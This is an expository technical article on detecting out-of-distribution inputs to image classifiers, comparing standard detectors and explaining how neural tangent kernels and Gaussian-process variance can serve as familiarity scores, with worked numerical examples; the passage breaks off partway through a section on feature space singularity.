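# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with the neural tangent kernel

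## Out-of-distribution detection and the neural tangent kernel

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from outside the distribution that produced a model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID). A network trained to sort photographs into ten classes assigns one of the ten to any picture, and the detector should flag the pictures that belong to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie and a self-driving system that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data.

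The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are for a particular network. It compares their gradients rather than their pixels or activations, where an input's gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to each of its parameters. If a new input's gradient is unlike that of every training example, training did little to shape the network's output there, which is a reason to suspect that the input is OOD. Experiments are needed to tell whether this makes a good detector, and the baseline is simpler detectors that need only the network's outputs or activations.

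### The task and its kinds of shift

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. A high score usually means "normal", so the detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. In image classification, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, distinguishes normal from OOD images by their labels. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD.

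In a semantic shift, the input shows a class that is absent from the training data. In a covariate shift, the class is the same but its appearance changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes and illustrates them with street scenes: a bicycle is a semantic shift if the training data had none, while familiar objects at night are a covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift more formally as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged.

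The literal definition of OOD covers both new classes and changes in appearance, but most benchmarks count only new classes. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry dog as ID because the classifier should still answer "dog". In their full-spectrum detection, they add such images to the ID test set, so a detector is penalized for flagging them. An inspector of factory parts needs the detector to flag changes in surface appearance, because those changes are the defects. The same score can therefore work well for one purpose and badly for another.

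Benchmarks also grade the unknown classes by difficulty. *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, used "near-OOD" for datasets with only a semantic shift and "far-OOD" for those that also had an obvious change of style. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures but a hundred other classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD sets include the handwritten digits of MNIST, the photographed house numbers of SVHN, textures and scenes. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to separate near from far by the meaning of the labels, and grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The "near" label on ImageNet therefore partly reflects where earlier detectors did poorly.

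No detector can be best against every possible OOD distribution. In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) make the problem well-posed by aiming only to find the region where ID inputs can occur and flag any input outside it. Benchmarks test this only on the few OOD datasets available.

### Two metrics and a worked example

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random ID input as more normal than a random OOD input. Random ranking gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

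Suppose a detector gives twelve ID images a score of 0.95, seven a score of 0.70 and one a score of 0.30. Five OOD images get 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, or 95%. It also accepts one of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The twelve images at 0.95 score higher than all five OOD images (60 pairs), the seven at 0.70 score higher than four (28 pairs) and the one at 0.30 scores higher than two (2 pairs). That makes 90 of 100 pairs, so AUROC is 90%.

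Papers differ on whether they call ID or OOD inputs positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) call ID inputs positive in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which yields the FPR95 just described. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching all five OOD images requires a threshold above 0.80, which flags eight of the 20 ID images, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 40% instead of 20%. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

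### The detectors to beat

A classifier computes one number per class, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a detection score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their MNIST classifier gave pure Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, but MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because confidence on real digits was usually higher. MSP was less reliable when the OOD inputs were similar to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, it separated weblog text from newspaper text with an AUROC of only 61%.

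The softmax can give an unfamiliar input high confidence because it depends only on the differences between logits. For example, a classifier with three classes might give a familiar input logits (10, 4, 3) and an unfamiliar one logits (5, −1, −2). The unfamiliar input's logits are all lower by 5, but the differences between them are the same, so both inputs get a top probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.997.

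ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the top softmax probability and changes how the network arrives at it. It divides all logits by a temperature T, often as large as 1,000, and it first shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here S(x; T) is the top softmax probability at temperature T. The shift tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images. At a high temperature, S(x; T) is approximately (1/K)(1 + (f_max − f_mean)/T), so the score no longer saturates near 1 and follows the gap between the largest logit and the mean logit. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and crops from Tiny ImageNet as OOD inputs, FPR95 fell from 34.7% for MSP to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, which a deployed system would not have, but they report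 that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little.

Temperature alone would not separate the two inputs in the three-class example, since it too works on differences between logits. The Energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, does:

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

With T = 1, the negative energy is 10.003 for the familiar input and 5.003 for the strange one. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, switching from MSP to Energy cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% on average over six OOD datasets. AUROC rose by only one point on average, and it fell on textures and SVHN.

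Distance-based detectors ignore the class probabilities and look at the features h(x), usually the activations of the last hidden layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian per class, with its own mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Σ common to all classes, and score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

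M(x) = maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to departures in directions where the training features hardly vary. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, this score on the last layer reached an AUROC of 93.9%, below ODIN's 96.7%. It reached 99.1% after Lee and colleagues added an ODIN-like pixel shift and a weighted sum over several layers, so these additions account for much of the method's reputation.

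Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussians, having found that the features of each class failed a test of normality. They scale every feature vector to length one, z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and use the negative distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Their comparison puts all five detectors on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with averages over five OOD datasets (all figures in per cent):

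| Detector | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | FPR95 on SVHN | FPR95 on Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.7 | 90.9 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| ODIN | 38.4 | 93.0 | 53.8 | 43.4 |
| Energy | 38.0 | 93.1 | 54.4 | 42.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.9 | 86.5 | 9.2 | 83.5 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 29.2 | 94.6 | 28.0 | 47.8 |

The inventors of the winning method ran this comparison, and they used only the easier sort of OOD set. The ranking is less informative than the last two columns, where the Mahalanobis detector lets through 9% of the house numbers but 84% of the Places365 scenes. On the scenes it does worse than plain MSP. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and also found none that won on every dataset. Beating one of these baselines on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence for a kernel detector.

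Detectors based on generative density models matter mainly as history. Such a model estimates the probability density p(x) of the inputs, and flagging inputs of low density seems a direct way to detect those that are out of distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a model that computes the density exactly. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigned higher likelihoods on average to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 test images. It needed an average of 2.389 bits per dimension to encode the SVHN images and 3.464 for the CIFAR-10 images, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, failed in the same way. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods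 to CIFAR-10. For a restricted version of Glow, the group traced the effect to the means and variances of the pixel data, which have little to do with what the pictures show.

### From gradients to a kernel

Write f(x, θ) for a network with a single output, where the vector θ holds all P parameters. The gradient feature of an input x is the vector of derivatives

φ(x) = ∇_θ f(x, θ)

with one entry per parameter, and the NTK is the inner product of two such vectors:

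Θ(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

One step of training gives this number a meaning. Let the loss on a training example (x′, y′) be half the squared error. A gradient step with learning rate η then moves the parameters by −η (f(x′) − y′) φ(x′), and to first order the output at some other input x moves by

−η (f(x′) − y′) Θ(x, x′)

The kernel entry measures how strongly a correction to the network's output at x′ also changes its output at x. If the entry is zero, the output at x stays the same however closely the network fits x′.

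Over a whole training run the gradient features themselves change, because they depend on θ. The linearized network removes that complication. It is the first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀,

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + φ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where φ₀(x) is the gradient feature at θ₀. This function is linear in the parameters and still as nonlinear in x as the original network. Gradient descent on squared error can move θ − θ₀ only along the gradient features of the training examples, so the final displacement is some weighted sum of them. Call the training inputs X, the vector of their targets Y and the vector of weights a. Fitting every target exactly requires f₀(X) + Θ(X, X) a = Y. Solving for a and inserting the result gives the prediction after training, which Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through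 the Neural Tangent Kernel*, state in this form:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀(x) is the untrained network's output at the new input, and Y − f₀(X) lists its errors on the N training examples. The row Θ(x, X) holds the N kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. The N × N matrix Θ(X, X) holds the kernel values among the training inputs, and its inverse keeps near-copies of an example from each counting in full. The formula is kernel regression with a kernel computed from the network's gradients. It assumes squared error, a small learning rate, training to convergence and an invertible matrix. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead, so for them the formula is at best an approximation.

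### One entry by hand

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and no biases,

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 1. A positive input activates only the first unit, and a negative input only the second. At x = 1 the derivatives with respect to (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) are (2, 0, 1, 0), and at x = 2 they are (4, 0, 2, 0). The kernel entry is

Θ(1, 2) = 2·4 + 0·0 + 1·2 + 0·0 = 10

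At x = −1 the gradient feature is (0, −1, 0, 1), so Θ(1, −1) = 0.

Suppose we train the linearized version of this network on a single example, x = 1 with target 3. The initial output there is 2, so the error is 1, and Θ(1, 1) = 5. At x = 2, training changes the prediction from 4 to 4 + (10/5)·1 = 6. At x = −1, the prediction stays at its initial value of 1, which comes entirely from the starting weights, and in practice these are random.

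Small kernel values can indicate that an input is unfamiliar. When every entry of Θ(x, X) is close to zero, and the inverse matrix does not amplify these values, training barely changes the output at x from its random initial value. A different initialization would therefore have given a different output. Several quantities capture this idea, including the posterior variance, which is the uncertainty about the output that remains after a Gaussian model is fitted to the training data.

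The same toy network also shows how the idea can fail. At x = 100 the gradient feature is (200, 0, 100, 0), and Θ(1, 100) = 500, a hundred times Θ(1, 1). Dividing by the lengths of the two gradient vectors does not help, because the cosine between them is exactly 1. The normalized kernel is therefore at its maximum for an input a hundred times larger than the only training example, and the network extrapolates in a straight line to 300. Although a small kernel value may indicate that training had little effect on the network's output at an input, a large value does not show that the input resembles the training data in any sense a user would care about.

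### Three kernels under one name

The abbreviation NTK stands in the literature for three different objects, and results about one do not automatically hold for the others.

The limiting kernel belongs to an infinitely wide network. Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the NTK, showed that as the layers widen the kernel at a random initialization converges to a fixed function of the two inputs. The particular random weights drop out, and only the architecture and the scale of the initialization remain. For a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, the expository post *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* and a correction in its comments lead to

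Θ∞(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ κ(u), with κ(u) = [2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π

where u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. For inputs in the same direction κ is 2, and at right angles it is about 0.32. It first reaches 0 at an angle of about 113 degrees, is slightly negative at wider angles, and returns to 0 for opposite directions. Images with non-negative pixel values never make an angle wider than a right angle, so unless somebody first subtracts the mean, none of these values comes near zero. A detector then has to work with differences of degree. Labels appear nowhere in the formula, so with this kernel a new class can stand out only through its appearance.

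The empirical NTK at initialization is computed from a finite network before training, so it varies with the random initialization. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this noise itself affects the predictions of linearized networks. The kernel-regression formula holds for the linearized network at any width, but it describes the real network only in the kernel regime, where the kernel barely changes during training. Very wide networks under common parametrizations are in this regime. The proven bound on the gap between a network and its linearization shrinks as the inverse square root of the width, and Kobayashi and colleagues found experimentally that the change in the kernel shrinks faster, roughly as the inverse of the width. Rescaling the output can also put a network of ordinary size in this regime.

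The empirical NTK after training uses the gradients at the final weights. Networks of practical size mostly leave the kernel regime, and their kernel changes considerably during training. In classifiers, it tends to become large between inputs of the same class and small between inputs of different classes, which researchers call NTK alignment. Unlike the limiting kernel, this kernel depends on the labels, which might help with semantic shift. But if the final kernel is substituted for the initial one in the formula above, the formula no longer follows from how the network was trained. It therefore no longer proves that a small kernel value leaves the output at its random starting point. Only the narrower statement about a single gradient step from the final weights still holds.

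The size of the kernel matrix is another obstacle for trained networks. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries per output, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs. Seleznova and colleagues reduce the outputs to one by taking the largest logit, average the gradients within each class, and use only some of the network's parameters. Results from such a detector are evidence about this compressed gradient kernel of a trained network and do not confirm or refute the theory of infinitely wide networks.

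## Kernels of infinitely wide, untrained networks

An infinitely wide network is the easiest place to test the idea because it needs no training. Besides the limiting NTK, such a network has a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel K(x, x′), which is the covariance between the network's outputs at x and x′ over random draws of the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivatives with respect to the output weights are the hidden activations, and their inner products give the NNGP kernel. The NTK is the sum of this kernel and a second term that comes from the derivatives with respect to the first-layer weights.

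Most of the evidence below comes from NNGP kernels. It probably applies to the NTK too, because Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* that the variance computed with the NTK followed the same trends.

### Posterior variance as an OOD score

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive, the value at x has variance K(x, x). Observing the function at the training inputs X leaves the posterior variance

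σ²(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

The second term is the part of the prior uncertainty that the training inputs remove. If the targets are noisy, the noise variance is added to the diagonal of K(X, X). A detector flags x when σ²(x) exceeds a threshold. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) presents this variance as an advantage over conventional networks, for which uncertainty is hard to obtain. Computing the variance requires a matrix inverse, and doubling the training set multiplies the work of inversion by about eight.

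Like the limiting kernel, the variance does not depend on the training labels, so shuffling them would leave every score unchanged, provided the kernel and noise level stay fixed. Using the NTK as K gives a valid Gaussian-process variance, but the variance of predictions across an ensemble of trained wide networks follows a different formula.

Adlam and colleagues tested an infinite-width prior on CIFAR-10. They passed the outputs of an NNGP through a softmax and averaged the class probabilities over the posterior, so their score is a confidence rather than σ² itself. The convolutional version had a mean confidence of 46% on SVHN and 47% on CIFAR-100, compared with 72% and 81% for the corresponding finite network.

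Lower confidence on OOD images helps a detector only if confidence on ID images stays higher. The NNGP classified 60.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3.1 points. Its mean confidence on those images was therefore between 58% and 64%, which is 10 to 18 points higher than on the OOD sets. By the same calculation, the finite network's gap was at most 14 points on SVHN and 5 on CIFAR-100. The prior may well help with CIFAR-100, the harder OOD set, but differences between means do not determine an AUROC, and both classifiers were weak by the standards of CIFAR-10.

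The variance formula can also use the gradients of a trained network. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) applies a Gaussian posterior to such features for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN and CIFAR-100 as OOD sets, so its results are evidence about a trained kernel.

### A blind spot in the ReLU kernel

Take a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) and no biases. Scaled so that K(x, x) = ‖x‖², its NNGP kernel is

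K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ g(θ), with g(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

where θ is the angle between the inputs. The function g falls from 1 for inputs in the same direction to 1/π ≈ 0.318 at right angles and 0 for opposite directions.

If the only training input is (1, 0), observed without noise, the posterior variance at (0, 1) is 1 − 0.318² ≈ 0.90, so 90% of the prior variance remains. At (10, 0), the prior variance is 100 and the kernel value with the training input is 10. The posterior variance there is 100 − 10²/1 = 0, so the prediction has no uncertainty even though the input is ten times larger than the training input.

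The formula is correct here because a bias-free ReLU network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c for any weights. Every function drawn from the prior is therefore linear along the ray from the origin through (1, 0). One observation on that ray determines the function along the whole ray, so all functions that fit the data agree at (10, 0).

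Homogeneity has a wider consequence. For any training set, and for any depth,

σ²(cx) = c² σ²(x)

Halving the brightness of a picture cuts its variance to a quarter, whether or not the picture resembles the training data. A detector with a fixed threshold above zero will therefore accept any OOD image that is dark enough. The bias-free NTK scales the same way and has the same problem.

Adding a bias to each hidden unit, with the same variance as the weights, amounts to appending a constant 1 to every input. The training input becomes (1, 0, 1) and the large one (10, 0, 1), which no longer point in the same direction. The table compares the resulting variances with those of a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), also known as a radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

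| Test input | ReLU, no biases | ReLU with biases | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.009 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Biases make the large input detectable, but the raw variance still depends heavily on input length. The raw variance is higher at (10, 0) than at (0, 1), but only 35% of the prior variance remains at (10, 0), compared with 63% at (0, 1). Moving further out along the first axis never raises the share above 43%. With the Gaussian kernel, practically all of the prior variance remains at (10, 0).

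Scaling every input to length one makes the prior variance the same everywhere, so dark images no longer escape detection just because they are dark. It doesn't help detect (10, 0), which becomes (1, 0) before the kernel is computed. Subtracting the average training image, as is common, only moves the origin, so a bias-free network then fails to detect an image that exaggerates how a training image differs from the average.

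### Variance and data density

The blind spot is one case of a more general objection. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, count an input as OOD if it is unlikely under the data distribution p(x) or lies outside its support, and they ask why posterior uncertainty should be high there. Bayesian inference does not guarantee that it will be. Suppose a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, no uncertainty remains, even in regions without training examples. Uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior over functions, which is determined by the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

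With a Gaussian kernel the link does exist. The variance can be rewritten as

σ²(x) = K(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) K(x, xᵢ)

where the coefficients βᵢ depend on x and on the training inputs. The first term is constant. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training point and adds up the bumps. Each bump fades with distance, so only nearby training points can lower the variance, and loosely speaking σ²(x) behaves like a constant minus p(x).

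The argument fails for ReLU kernels for two reasons. Their prior variance K(x, x) changes with the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no relation between the kernel values and Euclidean distance. In one experiment they placed 50 training points on two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but the ReLU network was not. Their networks had bias terms, so adding biases does not fix the problem. Finite width does not fix it either. When they sampled the posterior of finite networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, networks of moderate width already behaved much like the infinite ones.

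These demonstrations are in two dimensions. On images the Gaussian kernel loses most of its advantage, as D'Angelo and Henning's own supplementary results show. They trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two MNIST digits and used the posterior standard deviation to detect the other eight digits, or pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The figures are AUROC in per cent, averaged over five pairs of digits:

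| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, length scale 1 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| Gaussian, length scale 5 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian, length scale 10 | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 88.4 | 99.5 |

The differences on the other digits are small compared with the variation between pairs, which is about six points. On clothing, the kernel without a justification did slightly better than the one with a justification. But clothing fills more of the frame than a pen stroke, which gives the input vectors a larger norm, and the ReLU kernel's variance grows with the norm. The 99.5% may therefore partly reflect brightness.

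D'Angelo and Henning trace the Gaussian kernel's trouble to its length scale, the distance over which a bump fades. If the length scale is short, many ID test images fall outside every bump, and if it is long, OOD images fall inside. No length scale separates the two groups, because some OOD images are closer to the training images in Euclidean distance than some ID test images are. The density argument requires a short length scale and plentiful data, and 1,000 points are far too few in 784 dimensions.

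The ReLU kernel also had failures that are not visible in the averages. One ID test image had a much higher variance than one of the clothing images, and the points of lowest variance on planes through image space barely looked like digits. D'Angelo and Henning have therefore shown that a high AUROC on one OOD set does not make the variance a measure of familiarity, though the variance may still be useful as a detector.

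They also argue that good generalization can work against detection. In their example, the targets follow a noisy sine wave. Replacing a Gaussian kernel with a periodic one reduced the test error from 0.029 to 0.014, because the periodic prior assumes that the wave repeats. For the same reason, the predictions stayed confident far outside the training range. That confidence is justified if the wave does continue. The same applies to the homogeneous network. If the target really does grow in proportion to the input, certainty at (10, 0) is appropriate for prediction, but it makes the network worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

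### Making the tangent kernel shift-invariant

A network can be built to have a kernel of the Gaussian type. The desired property is shift invariance, also called stationarity, which means that K(x, x′) depends only on the difference x − x′, so adding the same vector to both inputs does not change it. (Moving an object across a picture is a different kind of shift.) K(x, x) is then constant, so it does not depend on the length of x as it does for the ReLU kernel.

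*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) shows that periodic activation functions make the kernel of a network with one hidden layer stationary, while none of the standard activation functions do. With a stationary kernel, the predictive variance returns to its prior level away from the data. The paper contrasts this with earlier networks whose kernels are only locally stationary, because a Gaussian envelope shrinks them far from the origin. The prior variance of those networks falls to zero there, so predictions for sufficiently remote inputs appear perfectly certain.

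Jia, Nezhadarya and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Tests*, make the NTK shift-invariant by using cosine activations in the first layer and leaving the first-layer weights out of the gradient. They call the convolutional version the shift-invariant convolutional neural tangent kernel (SCNTK).

To see why the cosine works, take a hidden unit √2 cos(w·x + b) with Gaussian weights w and a phase b spread evenly over a full turn. The product of its values at two inputs is

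2 cos(w·x + b) cos(w·x′ + b) = cos(w·(x − x′)) + cos(w·(x + x′) + 2b)

Averaging over b removes the last term because b is uniformly distributed. The Gaussian biases in D'Angelo and Henning's cosine networks leave part of it. Averaging the other term over w gives exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), a Gaussian kernel whose length scale ℓ depends on the variance of the weights.

In a fully connected network, the covariance at each later layer depends only on K(x, x), K(x′, x′) and K(x, x′) from the layer before. Because the first layer's covariance is shift-invariant, the first two are constant and the third depends only on x − x′, so the covariance at every later layer is shift-invariant too, even if those layers use other activations. The NTK is a sum of products of such quantities, so it is also shift-invariant as long as it excludes the gradients with respect to the first-layer weights. Those gradients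 contain the factor x, which would add terms in x·x′ to the kernel, and x·x′ depends on the inputs' positions as well as their difference.

With a single hidden layer, this construction reduces to the plain Gaussian kernel, so anything new must come from the additional layers and the convolutions, which compare small patches of the image before combining them. *Efficient Statistical Tests* motivates the construction on the grounds that ordinary shift-invariant kernels fail to capture the invariances of high-dimensional images. D'Angelo and Henning saw this weakness on MNIST, where Euclidean distance between pixels was a poor guide to similarity. A network on top of the Gaussian kernel may measure similarity better, but shift invariance alone does not ensure that it will.

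Periodic functions can also transform the data before it reaches the network. *Random at First, Fast at Last* (Sergazinov, Wu and Yin, 2025) passes tabular data through random Fourier features, a fixed set of sines and cosines. When the sines and cosines are paired, the transformed inputs all have the same length, and the NTK of a fully connected network applied to them is shift-invariant.

### Testing a batch and flagging one input

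Jia and colleagues use their kernel mainly for two-sample tests, which ask whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the average feature vectors of the two samples. For n training inputs xᵢ and m new inputs zⱼ,

MMD² = ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ) ‖²

where φ(x)·φ(x′) = K(x, x′). Multiplying out the square gives an expression in kernel values alone: the average within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. A kernel is called characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Jia and colleagues prove conditions under which theirs is.

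A permutation test sets the threshold. It pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the pool at random into two new samples, and recomputes MMD for each split. If the original MMD exceeds 95% of the recomputed values, the test rejects the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution.

For two samples of 2,000 images each, the kernel expression involves a matrix of 16 million entries. The random-feature approximation avoids this matrix by replacing the infinitely long φ(x) with a finite random vector whose inner products approximate the kernel, such as the gradient of a finite network with random weights. This requires computing only 4,000 vectors and two averages, and each shuffle only averages the same vectors again. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of images.

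A rejection applies to the whole batch and does not identify the odd images in it. Suppose a change of camera shifts a score by a tenth of its standard deviation. The AUROC for single images is then about 53%, hardly better than chance, but the averages of two batches of 2,000, one from each camera, differ by about three standard errors, which a test will usually detect. Conversely, a single bizarre image among 2,000 normal ones barely moves the average, so the batch passes.

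The same features can also score a single input. Setting m = 1 in the MMD formula leaves

‖φ(x) − φ̄‖² = K(x, x) − (2/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + constant

where φ̄ is the average training feature. Because the kernel is shift-invariant, K(x, x) is constant too, and the score ranks inputs by their average similarity to the training set. With the plain Gaussian kernel, this average is a kernel density estimate up to a scale factor. With a ReLU kernel, the term K(x, x) would add a penalty for length. Unlike the posterior variance, the score needs no matrix inverse, but it also makes no allowance for near-copies, so a small cluster of unusual training images gives little protection to new images like them.

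Jia and colleagues prefer a fixed kernel because training a kernel uses up part of the test data. This applies, for example, to the deep kernels that Liu, Xu and colleagues optimize for statistical power in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020). When samples are few and the dimension is high, a fixed kernel that is expressive enough may do better, since all the data can go to the test. Other work also applies the NTK to batch testing. *Neural Tangent Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) uses it to save memory and to take in new samples as they arrive, and *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis* (2024) relates such kernel tests to real networks early in training.

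Jia and colleagues tested whether the SCNTK could distinguish ordinary MNIST digits from perturbed and shifted ones, using a Gaussian kernel on a random network's features as a baseline. To compare it with trained methods, they tested MNIST against digits from a generative network, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs in the same ten classes. *Efficient Statistical Tests* reports higher detection accuracy than existing non-parametric methods and describes the kernel as competitive with methods that require training. None of these comparisons introduces a new class. They support the SCNTK as a test for covariate shift in a batch, but do not show how well it would detect a single image of something absent from the training data.

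## Distance from the point where unfamiliar features gather

The NTK can also explain a detector that doesn't compute it. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that a trained network maps OOD inputs to features that cluster around one point, which they call the feature space singularity. They score an input by the distance between its features and this point, the feature space singularity distance (FSSD). A short distance means that the input is probably OOD. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors instead measure how far an input lies from the training data.

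### The cluster

Huang and colleagues fed ordinary ImageNet pictures to a face-recognition network trained on MS-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs from the web. The features of these pictures clustered. Images without faces were closest to the cluster's centre, followed by face-like objects, poor photographs of faces and finally good ones.

A second demonstration tracks features while LeNet, a small convolutional network, trains on MNIST digits, with FashionMNIST clothing images as OOD inputs. Before training, the features of both datasets lay around the same point. During training, the dig` features moved away from it quickly, while the clothing features moved slowly and stayed nearby. A ResNet-34 with random weights also gave CIFAR-10 and SVHN images similar features, and Huang and colleagues report that most popular architectures do the same before training.

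### Why unfamiliar features stay behind

Let F_t(x) be the feature vector of input x at time t during training, and let θ be the parameters of the layers that compute it. The loss depends on the features of the training examples x₁, …, x_M. Write g_m(t) for the derivative of the loss with respect to the feature vector of x_m. Moving that vector against g_m lowers the loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the parameters change at the rate

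dθ/dt = −Σ_m (∂F_t(x_m)/∂θ)ᵀ g_m(t)

By the chain rule, the feature vector of any other input x then moves at the rate

dF_t(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ_t(x, x_m) g_m(t), with Θ_t(x, x_m) = (∂F_t(x)/∂θ) (∂F_t(x_m)/∂θ)ᵀ

Here Θ_t is an empirical NTK for the features instead of the logits. Each kernel entry is a small matrix because a feature vector has many components. The terms g_m are the same for every x, so at any moment the features of two inputs can move at different speeds only if the inputs' kernel values with the training examples differ.

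Adding up the movement from the start of training to its end, at time T, gives F_T(x) − F₀(x). If every input starts near the same point F*, the length of this difference is approximately the distance from F*. If the kernel also stays fixed, it can come out of the sum over time:

‖F_T(x) − F*‖ ≈ ‖Σ_m Θ(x, x_m) ν_m‖

where ν_m is the sum of g_m(t) over the whole of training. It represents the total pull of training example m.

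Suppose there is one training example with a pull of length 5, and the kernel entry is a single number. An input with a kernel value of 0.9 moves 4.5 units from the starting point, and one with a kernel value of 0.1 moves 0.5. A threshold of 2 accepts the first input and flags the second.

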